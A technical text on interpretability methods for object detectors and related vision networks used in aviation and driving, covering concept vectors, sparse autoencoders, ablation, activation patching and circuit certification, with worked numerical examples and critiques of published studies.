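The linear model learns from examples, so it can learn its own shortcuts. If every example of a runway edge has grass beside it, the "runway edge" vector may partly represent grass. Schwalbe and colleagues tested for this in seven networks, including a YOLO model and DETR. They trained Net2Vec models for 70 object classes, then cut the objects out of test photographs and pasted them onto ten kinds of background.

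The background often affected the IoU. For aeroplanes, the IoU was 11% higher in fields than against a random mix of backgrounds, but 20% lower indoors and 27% lower in front of machinery. These figures are averages over all seven networks, so they don't show the results for the two detectors alone.

The team considers the results on roads alarming and thinks the models for some animals use fields as additional evidence. The numbers only partly support this. On roads, the score for cars fell 7%, but the scores for horses, cows and sheep changed by about 1% or less. In fields, the score for horses rose 8%, but cars rose 11% and trains 15%, so a plain field may just be an easy background for any object. Cats are a more convincing case because their score rose 8% indoors, where the scores for most other objects fell, and people mostly photograph cats indoors.

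Such a bias can come from the photographs used to train the concept model or from the network itself. The team retrained the concept models on objects with random backgrounds to separate the two causes. Any weakness that remains after this probably comes from the network. The new vectors differed considerably from the old ones and coped better with changes of background, and one pasted copy of each photograph was enough to produce a benefit. This precaution would take little effort for anyone who wanted to offer a concept score as evidence.

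### Concepts that a detector has but doesn't use

Even an unbiased concept model shows only that the information is present in a detector, not that the detector relies on it. Of the two runway detectors described earlier, one relies on edges and the other on haze. A linear model could probably find haze in both, because haze makes a whole region paler and early filters respond to brightness. It might also find runway edges in both, because the filters that the haze detector uses to outline a pale band would also respond to a runway's sides. An applicant could then truthfully report that the haze detector represents runway edges, even though that detector would miss most runways on a clear day.

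TCAV comes closer to showing that the detector uses a concept, because it measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in that concept. But when the detector's confidence in a runway is already very high, such a change may barely affect the output, whichever concept is tested. A more direct test is to remove the feature or change it substantially and see what happens to the boxes.

A low concept score is also hard to interpret. *FastCAV*, like the original TCAV paper, takes poor separation to mean that the network hasn't sufficiently learned the concept. Schwalbe suggests that if a concept can't be found, the detector probably doesn't depend on it, but she warns that this assumes the concept model has trained properly. The labels might also be too crude, the inspector might have searched the wrong layer, or the network might represent the concept in a way that no linear model can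 read. This matters most when the applicant wants to show that something harmful is absent, because a failed search for haze is weaker evidence than a successful search for runway edges.

All these methods also depend on someone choosing the concepts and labelling examples of them. Someone inspecting the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would probably have labelled manes, saddles and riders. Even a perfect search for those concepts could have missed the tag, because no one would have labelled it.

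## How can features that nobody named in advance be found?

An engineer can collect a detector's activations on many images and use an algorithm to break them into recurring patterns. The engineer then looks at the images in which each pattern is strongest. This can reveal features that nobody suspected in advance, such as haze or a copyright tag, but a person still has to recognise them in the images.

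### Why single units are hard to read

Examining individual units, such as filters, would be simplest, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as both filters did in the earlier runway-edge example. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units.

A detector can represent more features than it has filters if few of those features occur in the same place. A runway edge alone produced the activations (3, 3), a barrier (4, 0) and a hedge (0, 4), so two filters were enough to tell the three apart. But a barrier next to a hedge would produce (4, 4), which looks like a strong runway edge.

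According to the linear-direction hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and the contributions of features that occur together add up. If this is right, finding a network's features means finding these directions.

Some features probably can't be represented by a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A detector might represent a runway's heading in a similar way.

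A direction doesn't come with a name either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people interpret a unit by looking at the examples that activate it, so they are actually interpreting a set of examples. Whether a unit seems to have several meanings therefore depends partly on human vocabulary. For example, if a unit responds to any long, straight boundary between a pale surface and a dark one, an inspector might list runways, motorways and canals as three separate meanings, although the unit responds to the same pattern in all three.

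### Rebuilding a vector from a few atoms

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms, from which an algorithm can rebuild any activation vector approximately while using only a few atoms at a time. To learn one, the algorithm looks for the dictionary D and the codes zᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖², with at most k non-zero numbers in each zᵢ.

Here xᵢ is one activation vector, each column of D is an atom, and zᵢ lists how much of each atom to use. The expression sums the squared differences between the original vectors and the rebuilt ones. D usually has more atoms than a vector has activations, to allow for superposition.

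Suppose a layer has three filters and the dictionary has four atoms, each of length 1. At one position in an image, the activation vector is x = (3, 4, 2). Each score in the table is the dot product of an atom and x, which measures how well they match.

| Atom | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Runway edge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |
| Haze | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Grass | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.2 |
| Hedge | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 |

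Two atoms rebuild the vector exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The code is (5, 2, 0, 0), which an engineer would read as a runway edge in some haze.

This reading is possible because only two atoms are allowed, and no other pair rebuilds x exactly. With three allowed, about 9.6 of haze, 3.75 of grass and 6.7 of hedge would also rebuild x exactly, and the engineer would conclude that there was no runway edge.

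The method assumes that the simplest explanation is the right one, which isn't always true. In the two-filter example, a barrier beside a hedge gives (4, 4), which a sparse dictionary would wrongly represent with a single runway-edge atom.

### K-SVD

In practice, the algorithm has to find both the atoms and the codes. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, improves each in turn. The K is the number of atoms, and SVD stands for singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the direction that best fits a set of vectors.

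1. Start with a rough dictionary, such as K randomly chosen activation vectors scaled to length 1.
2. Keep the atoms fixed and find a code for each activation vector, usually by matching pursuit. This picks the atom that matches the vector best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains until it has used k atoms.
3. Take one atom and all the vectors whose codes use it. Subtract the contributions of the other atoms from these vectors, and use SVD to find the single direction that best fits the remainders. This direction replaces the atom, and the strengths in the codes change to match.
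4. Do the same for every other atom, then return to step 2. Stop when the error barely falls.

For x = (3, 4, 2), matching pursuit first picks the runway edge atom with a strength of 5. Subtracting its contribution leaves (0, 0, 2), which the haze atom fully explains.

As an example of step 3, suppose the haze atom still points in the wrong direction and three vectors use it. The algorithm subtracts the other atoms' contributions from each vector, leaving (0, 0, 2), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3). All three point along (0, 0, 1), so this becomes the new haze atom, with strengths of 2, 1 and 3. Real remainders never line up this neatly, so SVD finds the direction with the smallest total squared error.

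K-SVD can produce different dictionaries from different starting points. The standard version is also slow on large datasets because it has to find a new code for every activation vector in each round. A detector with a 50 by 50 feature map produces 25 million of these vectors from 10,000 images.

### The top-k sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for each code with a small neural network. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the steps for the top-k version:

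1. Centre the activation vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by a matrix of encoder weights, which gives one score per atom.
3. Keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero, along with any negative ones.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its atom and add up the results to get the rebuilt vector.
5. During training, compare the rebuilt vector with the original and adjust the encoder weights and the atoms to reduce the difference.

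In the toy example (leaving out step 1), suppose the encoder weights are the same as the atoms and k is 2. The scores are 5, 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the autoencoder keeps the 5 and the 2 and rebuilds (3, 4, 2). Each entry in the code is also called a unit, so this autoencoder has a runway-edge unit and a haze unit. Some units may never become active, so training often adds a term that makes unused units reconstruct part of the remaining error.

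The autoencoder can train on small batches and encode a new vector in one step, so it suits large networks, but its search is less careful. Suppose the haze atom were (0, 0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps the runway edge atom. Ten units of runway edge and five of haze would give (6, 11, 4), but the scores would be 12.4 and 9.8 because each would include some of the other atom's contribution. A common form of matching pursuit recalculates all the strengths after each choice and recovers 10 and 5. An autoencoder can correct some of this error by learning encoder weights that differ from the atoms, but it still computes each score as a single weighted sum.

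Hindupur and colleagues also object that top-k uses the same k for every vector. A patch of clear sky may contain one feature, while a patch with runway markings, lights and grass contains many. Zhang and colleagues note that top-k can set a unit with a positive score to zero because other units scored higher. A haze unit at zero therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about haze.

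### What BlueGlass found in Grounding DINO

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) of Intel Labs applied a top-k autoencoder to an object detector. BlueGlass is software for recording, storing and changing a model's activations, and the paper demonstrates it on Grounding DINO, a detector in the DETR family that takes an image and a text prompt describing the objects to find. Grounding DINO extends the DINO detector, which is unrelated to DINOv2, a general image model trained without labels.

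The team first measured how well several detectors performed on six datasets. Without further training, Grounding DINO reached an AP of 48.5 on COCO, compared with 58.3 for a DINO detector fine-tuned on that dataset. On EuroCity Persons, which shows pedestrians in street scenes, it reached only 22.1, while the fine-tuned detector reached 66.4. Grounding DINO as it stands is therefore far from accurate enough to certify for emergency braking, but it is a reasonable subject for trying out the method.

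They trained the autoencoder on activations from layer 4 of the decoder, the part of the network that turns queries into boxes. Each activation vector belongs to one query, and so to one candidate box. For every unit of the autoencoder, they collected the 64 vectors from COCO's validation images that activated it most strongly. A person then looked at the corresponding boxes and named what they had in common.

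Some units responded to animals, others to parts of objects, and one to groups of people playing outdoors. The team reports that the detector's training data had no labels for such concepts. This claim is doubtful for object parts, because the released versions of Grounding DINO also trained on boxes labelled with phrases, which often name things like a hand or a wheel.

The most interesting unit responded to hands and was often active when the detector predicted "knife" or "cell phone", even in images where the object was absent or unclear. Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut for predicting objects that people hold. The method is meant to find features like this one, which an inspector might miss when listing concepts to check in a knife detector, even if the list included blades and handles.

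However, the study shows only that the unit and the predictions occur together. The team ran no causal test of the hand unit, although BlueGlass includes a tool for changing activations. Knives and phones usually appear in someone's hand, so a detector that recognised a knife entirely by its blade would also have an active hand unit in most knife pictures. The false detections suggest more strongly that the detector relies on hands, but the paper doesn't count them. A useful first step would be to check whether, in images with hands but no knives, the detector reports a knife more often when the hand unit is strongly active. Even if it did, some other feature could be causing both. The paper's conclusion that the analysis uncovered correlations "which harm their reliability" is therefore too strong.

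Naming a unit from its 64 strongest examples is also risky. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images and Grounding DINO uses 900 queries per image, which makes 4.5 million vectors. If a unit is active for 1% of them, the 64 examples are about one in 700 of the cases in which it is active. For example, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a unit in DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

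*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly works only if the feature has a definite location in the image. A query in Grounding DINO draws on the whole image, so whatever activated the feature may be outside the box the person is looking at.

The paper also doesn't report k, the number of units, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, or how many units a person could interpret. Without these figures, an authority couldn't tell whether the hand unit was one of many interpretable units or one of a few among thousands that nobody could interpret. Researchers have since tested more generally whether such dictionaries are reliable, as a later section describes.

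### Reading class and position layer by layer

Nandigramwar and colleagues also examined when an object's class and position become easy to read in the decoder. At each decoder layer, they trained two probes, which are linear models like the concept models in the previous section. One predicted each object's class, and the other predicted the four coordinates of its box. The targets were the detector's own predictions rather than human-drawn labels, so the probes measured how close each layer was to the detector's final answer. The team scored the probes by AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

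In both Grounding DINO and the DINO detector, probe accuracy started below its final level, fell further in the middle layers and then rose sharply towards the end. The class probe's accuracy dipped only on datasets with many classes. The team describes three phases, in which the decoder extracts general features, reorganises them and then refines them for the task. They call this a universal phenomenon.

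Two closely related detectors are not enough to establish that. The middle layers might still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, so the dip doesn't show that they lose it. Detectors of this type also store each query's current box separately from its activation vector and adjust the box layer by layer, so the vector may not need to contain the full coordinates.

The result still matters to inspectors because a dictionary from a single layer could miss a feature that is easy to read in one layer and hard to read two layers later. The paper doesn't explain why the team chose layer 4 for the autoencoder.

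### Aircraft classifiers and driving planners

As of October 2026, BlueGlass appears to be the only published study that learns a sparse dictionary from a YOLO or DETR-type detector, though Valentin and colleagues have learned one from a runway network (covered in a later section). Before BlueGlass, researchers had tried the method on image classifiers, for instance in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), and some have since applied it to aircraft and driving.

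Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 units on the classifier's last layer of features. Without any labels for parts, Sharma found units for landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. These are close to the features Dolph and colleagues had hoped to find at NASA.

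None of the eight units that Sharma studied closely responded to only one feature. The unit for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s, so "part of a 737" might describe it equally well. When Sharma blurred the area around a unit's strongest response, the classifier changed its answer in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same image. Setting the unit to zero never changed the answer. The units therefore responded to parts of the image that affected the classifier's answer, but the classifier didn't depend on any single unit.

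The driving studies concern planners, which choose a path for the car directly from sensor data and do not output bounding boxes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) grouped the units of an autoencoder by how often they were active together. In 98.3% of scenes, they could tell from these groups whether the car's instruction was to go left, right or straight. The planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive.

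They then tested 9,000 images with different combinations of instructions and past motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the units' activity by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining variation, about two thirds, did not depend on the image. Some units did respond when they edited a traffic light or a stop sign in the image.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) found several units that responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. One of them affected the planner's prediction of whether a path would comply with traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. As with the hand unit, nobody had to suspect this link beforehand. Here the team also measured how the prediction changed when they replaced a unit's activation with its average value, which is stronger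 evidence that the unit affects the prediction than seeing both occur at the same time.

Motzkus and Bernhard also set three suspicious units to zero, and the planner's driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner kept to the drivable area more often but made less progress along its route. However, the score was very sensitive to the choice of autoencoder. The original planner scored 0.524, and inserting different top-k autoencoders without changing any units gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552. All of these autoencoders reproduced more than 96% of the variation in the activations, so even a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the effect of setting three random units to zero, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the units they chose.

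## How can one show that an internal feature causes a detection?

Engineers can make three different claims about a feature such as the hand unit that Nandigramwar and colleagues found in Grounding DINO. To claim that the detector represents hands, an engineer only has to show that the unit responds to them. To claim that the unit's activity correlates with "knife" detections, the engineer has to count how often the two occur together. The claim that matters for safety is that the detection depends on the unit. To show this, the engineer has to deliberately change the unit, which is called an intervention, and check whether the "knife" box disappears while the image stays the same.

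### Removing a feature

To ablate a feature, an engineer replaces its activation with another number and measures how the output changes. The choice of number can affect the result. In an earlier example, two filters had activations of (3, 3) at a runway edge, (4, 0) at a motorway barrier and (0, 4) at a hedge. Setting the first filter to zero at a runway edge gives (0, 3), close to the hedge pattern. The runway score might then fall because the later layers respond as if a hedge were present. Using the filter's average over the three cases gives about (2.3, 3), which still resembles a runway edge. The engineer could also use the filter's value from a randomly chosen image.

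Any large enough change to a network's activations will disturb its output, so ablation needs a control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes comparing the ablation with other changes of the same size at the same place. If removing the hand unit lowers the knife score by 0.30, and random changes of the same size lower it by 0.25 on average, then most of the drop is not specific to the hand unit.

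With a sparse autoencoder, the output can change before anyone edits a unit, as it did in Motzkus and Bernhard's driving planner. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by calculating the reconstruction error first and adding it back after the edit. If the true activation vector is (3, 4, 2.1) and the autoencoder rebuilds (3, 4, 2), the error is (0, 0, 0.1). Removing the haze atom leaves (3, 4, 0), and adding the error back gives (3, 4, 0.1). Without an edit, the procedure returns the original vector exactly, so any change in the output comes from the edit. (The error may still contain some of the haze, in which case the removal is incomplete.)

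Stevens and colleagues used this method to reduce a "blue feathers" unit in a picture of a blue jay, and the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another model, which labels each region of an image, they suppressed a "sand" unit everywhere. The model then labeled the sandy regions "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. One would expect these results if the units had the right names. But they chose which examples to show, and they don't count how often such edits fail or compare them with edits to other units.

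### Copying a feature from another image

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out the procedure, which uses a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differ in a chosen way. For the hand unit, the clean image might show a hand holding something unclear, and the corrupted image might be the same photograph with the hand painted out. The engineer runs both and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted image again with the hand unit's value from the clean run. The effect is

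M(corrupted run with the clean activation) − M(corrupted run),

where M is some measure of the output, here the knife score. If the score is 0.7 with the hand, 0.2 without it and 0.5 after the patch, the effect is 0.3. The hand unit would account for 60% of the difference between the two images.

Two controls are useful. Copying the hand unit's value from another image without a hand should change very little. Copying another unit that differs just as much between the two images should have less effect than copying the hand unit, or the result isn't specific to hands.

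Engineers can patch anything from one unit to a whole layer, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. But each patch needs another run, so testing every unit in a dictionary of 8,192 takes 8,192 runs per image pair. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, an approximation that takes less computation. Engineers could use it to choose which units to test with actual patching.

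Patching and ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Suppose a detector reports a knife when its score reaches 1, and a hand unit and a blade unit each add 1 to the score. In a picture with both a hand and a blade, ablating either unit leaves a score of 1, so the detector still reports a knife. In a picture with neither, patching in either unit raises the score from 0 to 1 and makes the detector report a knife. Either unit is sufficient for the detection, but neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, every single patch can change the decision while no single ablation does.

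An inspector who only removed units one at a time would therefore miss that the hand unit can cause a false detection by itself. This could also be why removing single units never changed the prediction of Sharma's aircraft classifier.

### Turning a feature up or down

Steering changes the strength of a feature without removing it. For a sparse autoencoder, the engineer replaces the activation vector h with

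h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w,

where z is the unit's activation, w is its atom and γ is the factor by which to multiply the activation. A γ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the unit, and 2 doubles it. The control is to move the vector by the same distance in other directions. If "knife" detections rise steadily as γ increases and don't rise in the controls, this is better evidence than a single comparison.

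Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turned steered activations back into images to see what a unit represents. Judging from ordinary examples, one unit seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it might equally have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Increasing the unit's activation made the tail whiter and changed little else.

However, when they steered units that describe small patches of an image, the measured response moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. It did so in 87% of cases for units that describe the whole image, which they steered through combinations of patch units. They attribute the failures partly to the autoencoder and to the network that generates the pictures. Engineers should therefore check that an edit has changed the intended feature before they interpret its effect on a detection.

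### Edits that create abnormal activations

An intervention can also produce activations that no real image would. If a hand unit never exceeds 6 on real photographs, steering it to 30 tests the later layers on an input that never occurred in training. A false knife detection at that level would show little about how the detector behaves in deployment.

The effect of an edit depends on its direction as well as its size. Gu and colleagues compared steering along a combination of sparse atoms with steering along the gradient, the direction in which the target feature rises fastest. With the gradient, the picture began to collapse once the edit exceeded about 1% of the overall size of the image's activations, whereas with the sparse combination the response kept rising until about 20%. Two edits of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how abnormal they are, so a size-matched random control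 might do more or less damage than the edit under test for that reason alone.

Patching uses values from real runs, but it can combine them in unnatural ways, for example by adding a strong hand signal to the activations of an empty street. *Size-Matched Nulls* also cites evidence that patching can work by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the network that can affect the output but normally doesn't.

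To reduce these risks, engineers can keep each unit's value within the range it takes on real images and check that the whole activation vector resembles vectors from such images. They can also try several replacement values. If a detection disappears when they set a unit to zero but not when they set it to its average, they can't yet say that the detection depends on the feature.

### A test for the hand unit

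These methods could show whether the hand unit causes false "knife" detections. Hands are a plausible cause, since *Knife and Threat Detectors* (2020) already listed hands, fists and palms as likely false positives.

1. Collect new photographs of hands without knives, knives in hands, knives without hands, and neither.
2. Run the unedited detector and count the images in which it reports a knife at the confidence threshold used in service.
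3. Replace the hand unit's activation in every query with its average over images without hands, add back the reconstruction error, and count again.
4. Repeat step 3 with other units that are about as active in the same images, and with random changes of the same size.
5. In the images with neither object, raise the hand unit to a level that is normal when a hand is present, and count the new false knives.
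6. Paint out the hands in the first group of photographs and run the unedited detector on them.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 photographs of each kind.

| Images in which the detector reports a knife | Unedited | Hand unit removed | Control edits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, no knife | 60 | 15 | 57 |
| Knife in a hand | 900 | 890 | 895 |
| Knife, no hand | 850 | 849 | 847 |

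Removing the hand unit eliminates 45 of the 60 false knife detections, while the control edits eliminate three, so the unit accounts for most of them. The detector finds real knives almost as well without the unit. If the second row had fallen to 500, that would have shown that the detector also relies on hands to find real knives.

If removing the unit had left 58 false knife detections, hands could still be the cause. Decoder layers in this family of detectors read from the image features repeatedly, so a later layer could bring back information about the hand after the edit. Step 6 would help reveal this. If painting out the hands eliminated the false detections but removing the unit didn't, the detector would probably be using hands through a path that doesn't include the unit.

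### Tracing one box back to its features

The test above starts with a suspected unit, but an engineer who starts with a strange detection needs to know which of thousands of features to test. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They call the method L-CRP (CRP stands for concept relevance propagation).

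The method starts from the class score of one chosen box, so each box gets its own explanation. It divides the score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.9, and its activation of 3 is the sum of 2 from a disc filter and 1 from a dog filter. The disc filter receives 0.6 and the dog filter 0.3.

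An ordinary heat map adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel through all the filters. For a detector, the result often just resembles the bounding box, so the engineer learns little from it. L-CRP instead follows the relevance through one filter at a time and draws a separate map for each. To show what a filter represents, it collects the images in which that filter was most relevant to a detection, rather than those in which it was most active. The engineer can then see, for example, that a frisbee's score came partly from a filter for dogs, and where in the picture the dog was.

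Dreyer and colleagues checked the relevance scores by setting filters to zero, starting with the most relevant. In two YOLO models, this reduced the box's class score roughly one and a half times as much as starting with the most active filters. This makes sense because a filter for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, while its relevance is specific to one box.

They also calculated how much of each filter's relevance fell outside the object's box. These context scores correlated fairly well (0.71 and 0.80 in the two YOLO models) with how much the filter's relevance changed when they disturbed the background. Each class needs its own scores because one filter may have several uses. For example, a filter for wave-like texture responded to blankets on beds, feathers on birds and water around boats.

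In the frisbee case, the team set the dog filters to zero. In pictures with a dog, the frisbee's logit, the number that the detector converts to a confidence, fell by about 6%. The same edit didn't change the logit significantly in pictures without a dog, which makes them a good control. But the effect is small, since a 6% fall from a logit of 2 would lower the confidence only from 0.88 to 0.87.

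Painting the dog out of one photograph made the detector miss the frisbee. This test used only one picture, but it removed every trace of the dog, while the filter edit leaves any information about the dog that other filters carry.

Filters for people mattered more to detecting surfboards than filters for surfboards did to detecting people. The training data would explain this, since 97% of surfboard pictures include a person but only 5% of pictures of people include a surfboard. Relevance scores therefore seem a good way to choose features to test, but they can't replace the test because the method calculates them without changing anything.

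### When boxes depend on each other

The effect of editing an internal feature is fairly easy to measure in a classifier, which gives one set of class scores per image. It is harder to measure in a detector, which returns many boxes, because changing one box can change which others are kept. Suppose a YOLO model places two overlapping boxes on a runway, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Non-maximum suppression deletes the second because it overlaps a more confident box. If an edit lowers the first to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged, the detector keeps the second box instead and still finds the runway with a confidence of 0.8. An engineer who measured only the first box would record a drop of 0.3, although the detector's confidence in the runway fell by only 0.1.

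In DETR and its relatives, the queries also exchange information through attention before they produce any boxes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, cut one of these links in DETR and in the DINO detector to study the effect. In each image, they chose an object and found the query that fitted it best (the leader) and the next best (the runner-up), measuring fit as the score for the correct class multiplied by the IoU. They then stopped the runner-up from receiving information from the leader in one decoder layer.

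As a control, they cut the leader's link to a different query that barely overlapped the object but resembled the runner-up in class score, activation size and attention to the leader. 710 images had a suitable set of queries for each model. The table compares the main edit with the control and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| What they measured | DETR | DINO detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the runner-up | +0.096 (0.070 to 0.121) | +0.037 (0.031 to 0.043) |
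| Quality of the whole set, original matching | −0.006 (−0.011 to −0.001) | −0.009 (−0.013 to −0.005) |
| Quality of the whole set, new matching | −0.002 (−0.005 to +0.001) | −0.007 (−0.011 to −0.004) |
| Quality of the final output | −0.002 (−0.005 to +0.001) | −0.007 (−0.011 to −0.004) |

The edited query improved in both models, but the set as a whole got worse. To find where the loss arises, Zhang and Zhang match each true object to one query and average the quality of the matched boxes. They then move from the control run to the edited run in four steps.

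Suppose an image contains a runway and an aircraft. In the control run, the leader has a quality of 0.80 and the runner-up 0.50 on the runway, while a third query has 0.60 on the aircraft. After the main edit, the runner-up's quality rises to 0.75, but the leader's falls to 0.60 and the third query's to 0.58.

| Step | What changes | Average quality | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing: all boxes come from the control run | 0.70 | |
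| Focal | The runner-up's box comes from the edited run | 0.70 | 0 |
| Spillover | All the other boxes come from the edited run too | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| Matching | Each object is free to match a different query | 0.665 | +0.075 |
| Selection | Only boxes that the detector would output count | 0.665 | 0 |

The runner-up's large gain has no effect at the focal step because the runway is still matched to the leader. The damage to the other queries appears as spillover. Rematching then recovers part of the loss by matching the runway to the improved runner-up.

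In the real data, rematching recovered about 73% of DETR's average loss but only 16% of the DINO detector's. Later intervals for DETR include zero, so the loss may have disappeared, while in the DINO detector it persisted to the final output. Zhang and Zhang show where the two models differ but not why. DETR's runner-up may have improved much more, which would let it take over the object more often. Despite DETR's average recovery, the rematched set got worse in 285 of the 710 images even though the runner-up improved.

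The paper doesn't conclude that the edit makes either model a worse detector, because its quality measure isn't average precision. The losses are also small, less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The links were selected by a fixed rule, so the results don't show how often other links would behave this way. The control edits a different query, so it isn't a perfect placebo.

They also don't claim to have found the mechanism, or that weakening such links in training would help. Cutting a link entirely may create abnormal activations, and the effects were different when they instead swapped attention weights while keeping the total the same. In a further experiment on COCO, cutting the link had too little effect to pass the experiment's check, so it couldn't show whether the main result carries over to other images.

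For the hand unit, this means counting the knives in the detector's final output, as the test above does, and checking the other objects too. Removing the unit might eliminate a false knife detection but also make the detector miss the person holding the object.

### Circuits and how stable they are

Several features usually contribute to a detection, so researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected units within a network that carry out a particular task. To find a circuit, they collect examples of the task, score each component by how much it contributes, and keep the highest-scoring ones. They can then switch off the rest of the network to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, or disrupt the circuit to test whether it is necessary.

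*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma et al., 2026) traces circuits in the image models CLIP and DINOv2. For example, CLIP's features for fire and a face might lead it to label an icon "angry". Adding strong noise to the paths that carried half of the measured contribution cut the probability of the correct answer about sevenfold. The same noise on matched random paths had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. This is good evidence that the paths matter, but the pictures were simple icons, and Ding and colleagues call their circuits approximations, not complete accounts.

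Circuits can change considerably when researchers add or replace a few of the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running any circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples. The standard set-up for images uses 1,000 subsets, leaving out each example with a probability of 0.6. The researchers keep a component only if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, allowing for sampling error. They also drop components that they cannot reliably place inside or outside the circuit.

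The guarantee covers up to r changes to the examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. With p as the probability of leaving out an example and τ as the required share of circuits,

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so r is 1. The standard guarantee for images therefore covers a change to one example, with 99.9% confidence. Leaving out 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but the method would then need a large collection to have enough examples left to work.

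If one example changes, 60% of random subsets leave it out and produce the same circuit as before. The change can therefore lower the share of circuits that include a component by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Anani and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the decision about each certified component does not change. But a component that fell to 55% would fail the 95% rule if someone reran the procedure on the new examples, so the formula seems to guarantee only that the component stays in most of the circuits.

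In a circuit for digital watches, the certified units responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the dropped ones responded to hands and wrists. The smaller circuit was also more accurate. But a stable component isn't necessarily part of the concept. If every runway photograph includes grass, a grass filter will appear in the circuit whichever photographs the procedure leaves out, so it will be certified. Anani and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept".

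The guarantee also doesn't establish that the circuit describes what the whole network does. This was tested separately by switching off everything outside the circuit. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, the certified circuits reached 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

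These scores are less impressive than they look because the team tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. The gap on ImageNet-A also means that the circuits leave out the parts that make the full network fail, which are the parts an inspector would want to find. Anani and colleagues tested image classifiers and a language model but no object detectors. In a detector, a circuit for one box might also have to include the other queries that influence that box.

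## What does a certification argument based on internal features look like?

In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues published an argument of this kind for a network that helps to land an aircraft. The network receives a crop of the camera image that already contains the runway and returns the positions of the runway's four corners, without a box, a class or a confidence score. It isn't an object detector, but it is closely related to one. In the landing system that *LARD 2.0* describes, a detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the corners inside that box, and a third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. The study concerns the second stage.

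Valentin and colleagues argue that a network should at least represent the runway's structure separately from incidental appearance, such as haze or colour, and that its output should depend mostly on the structure. During flight, a monitor should check that the network has found this structure in the current image.

### Finding the corners

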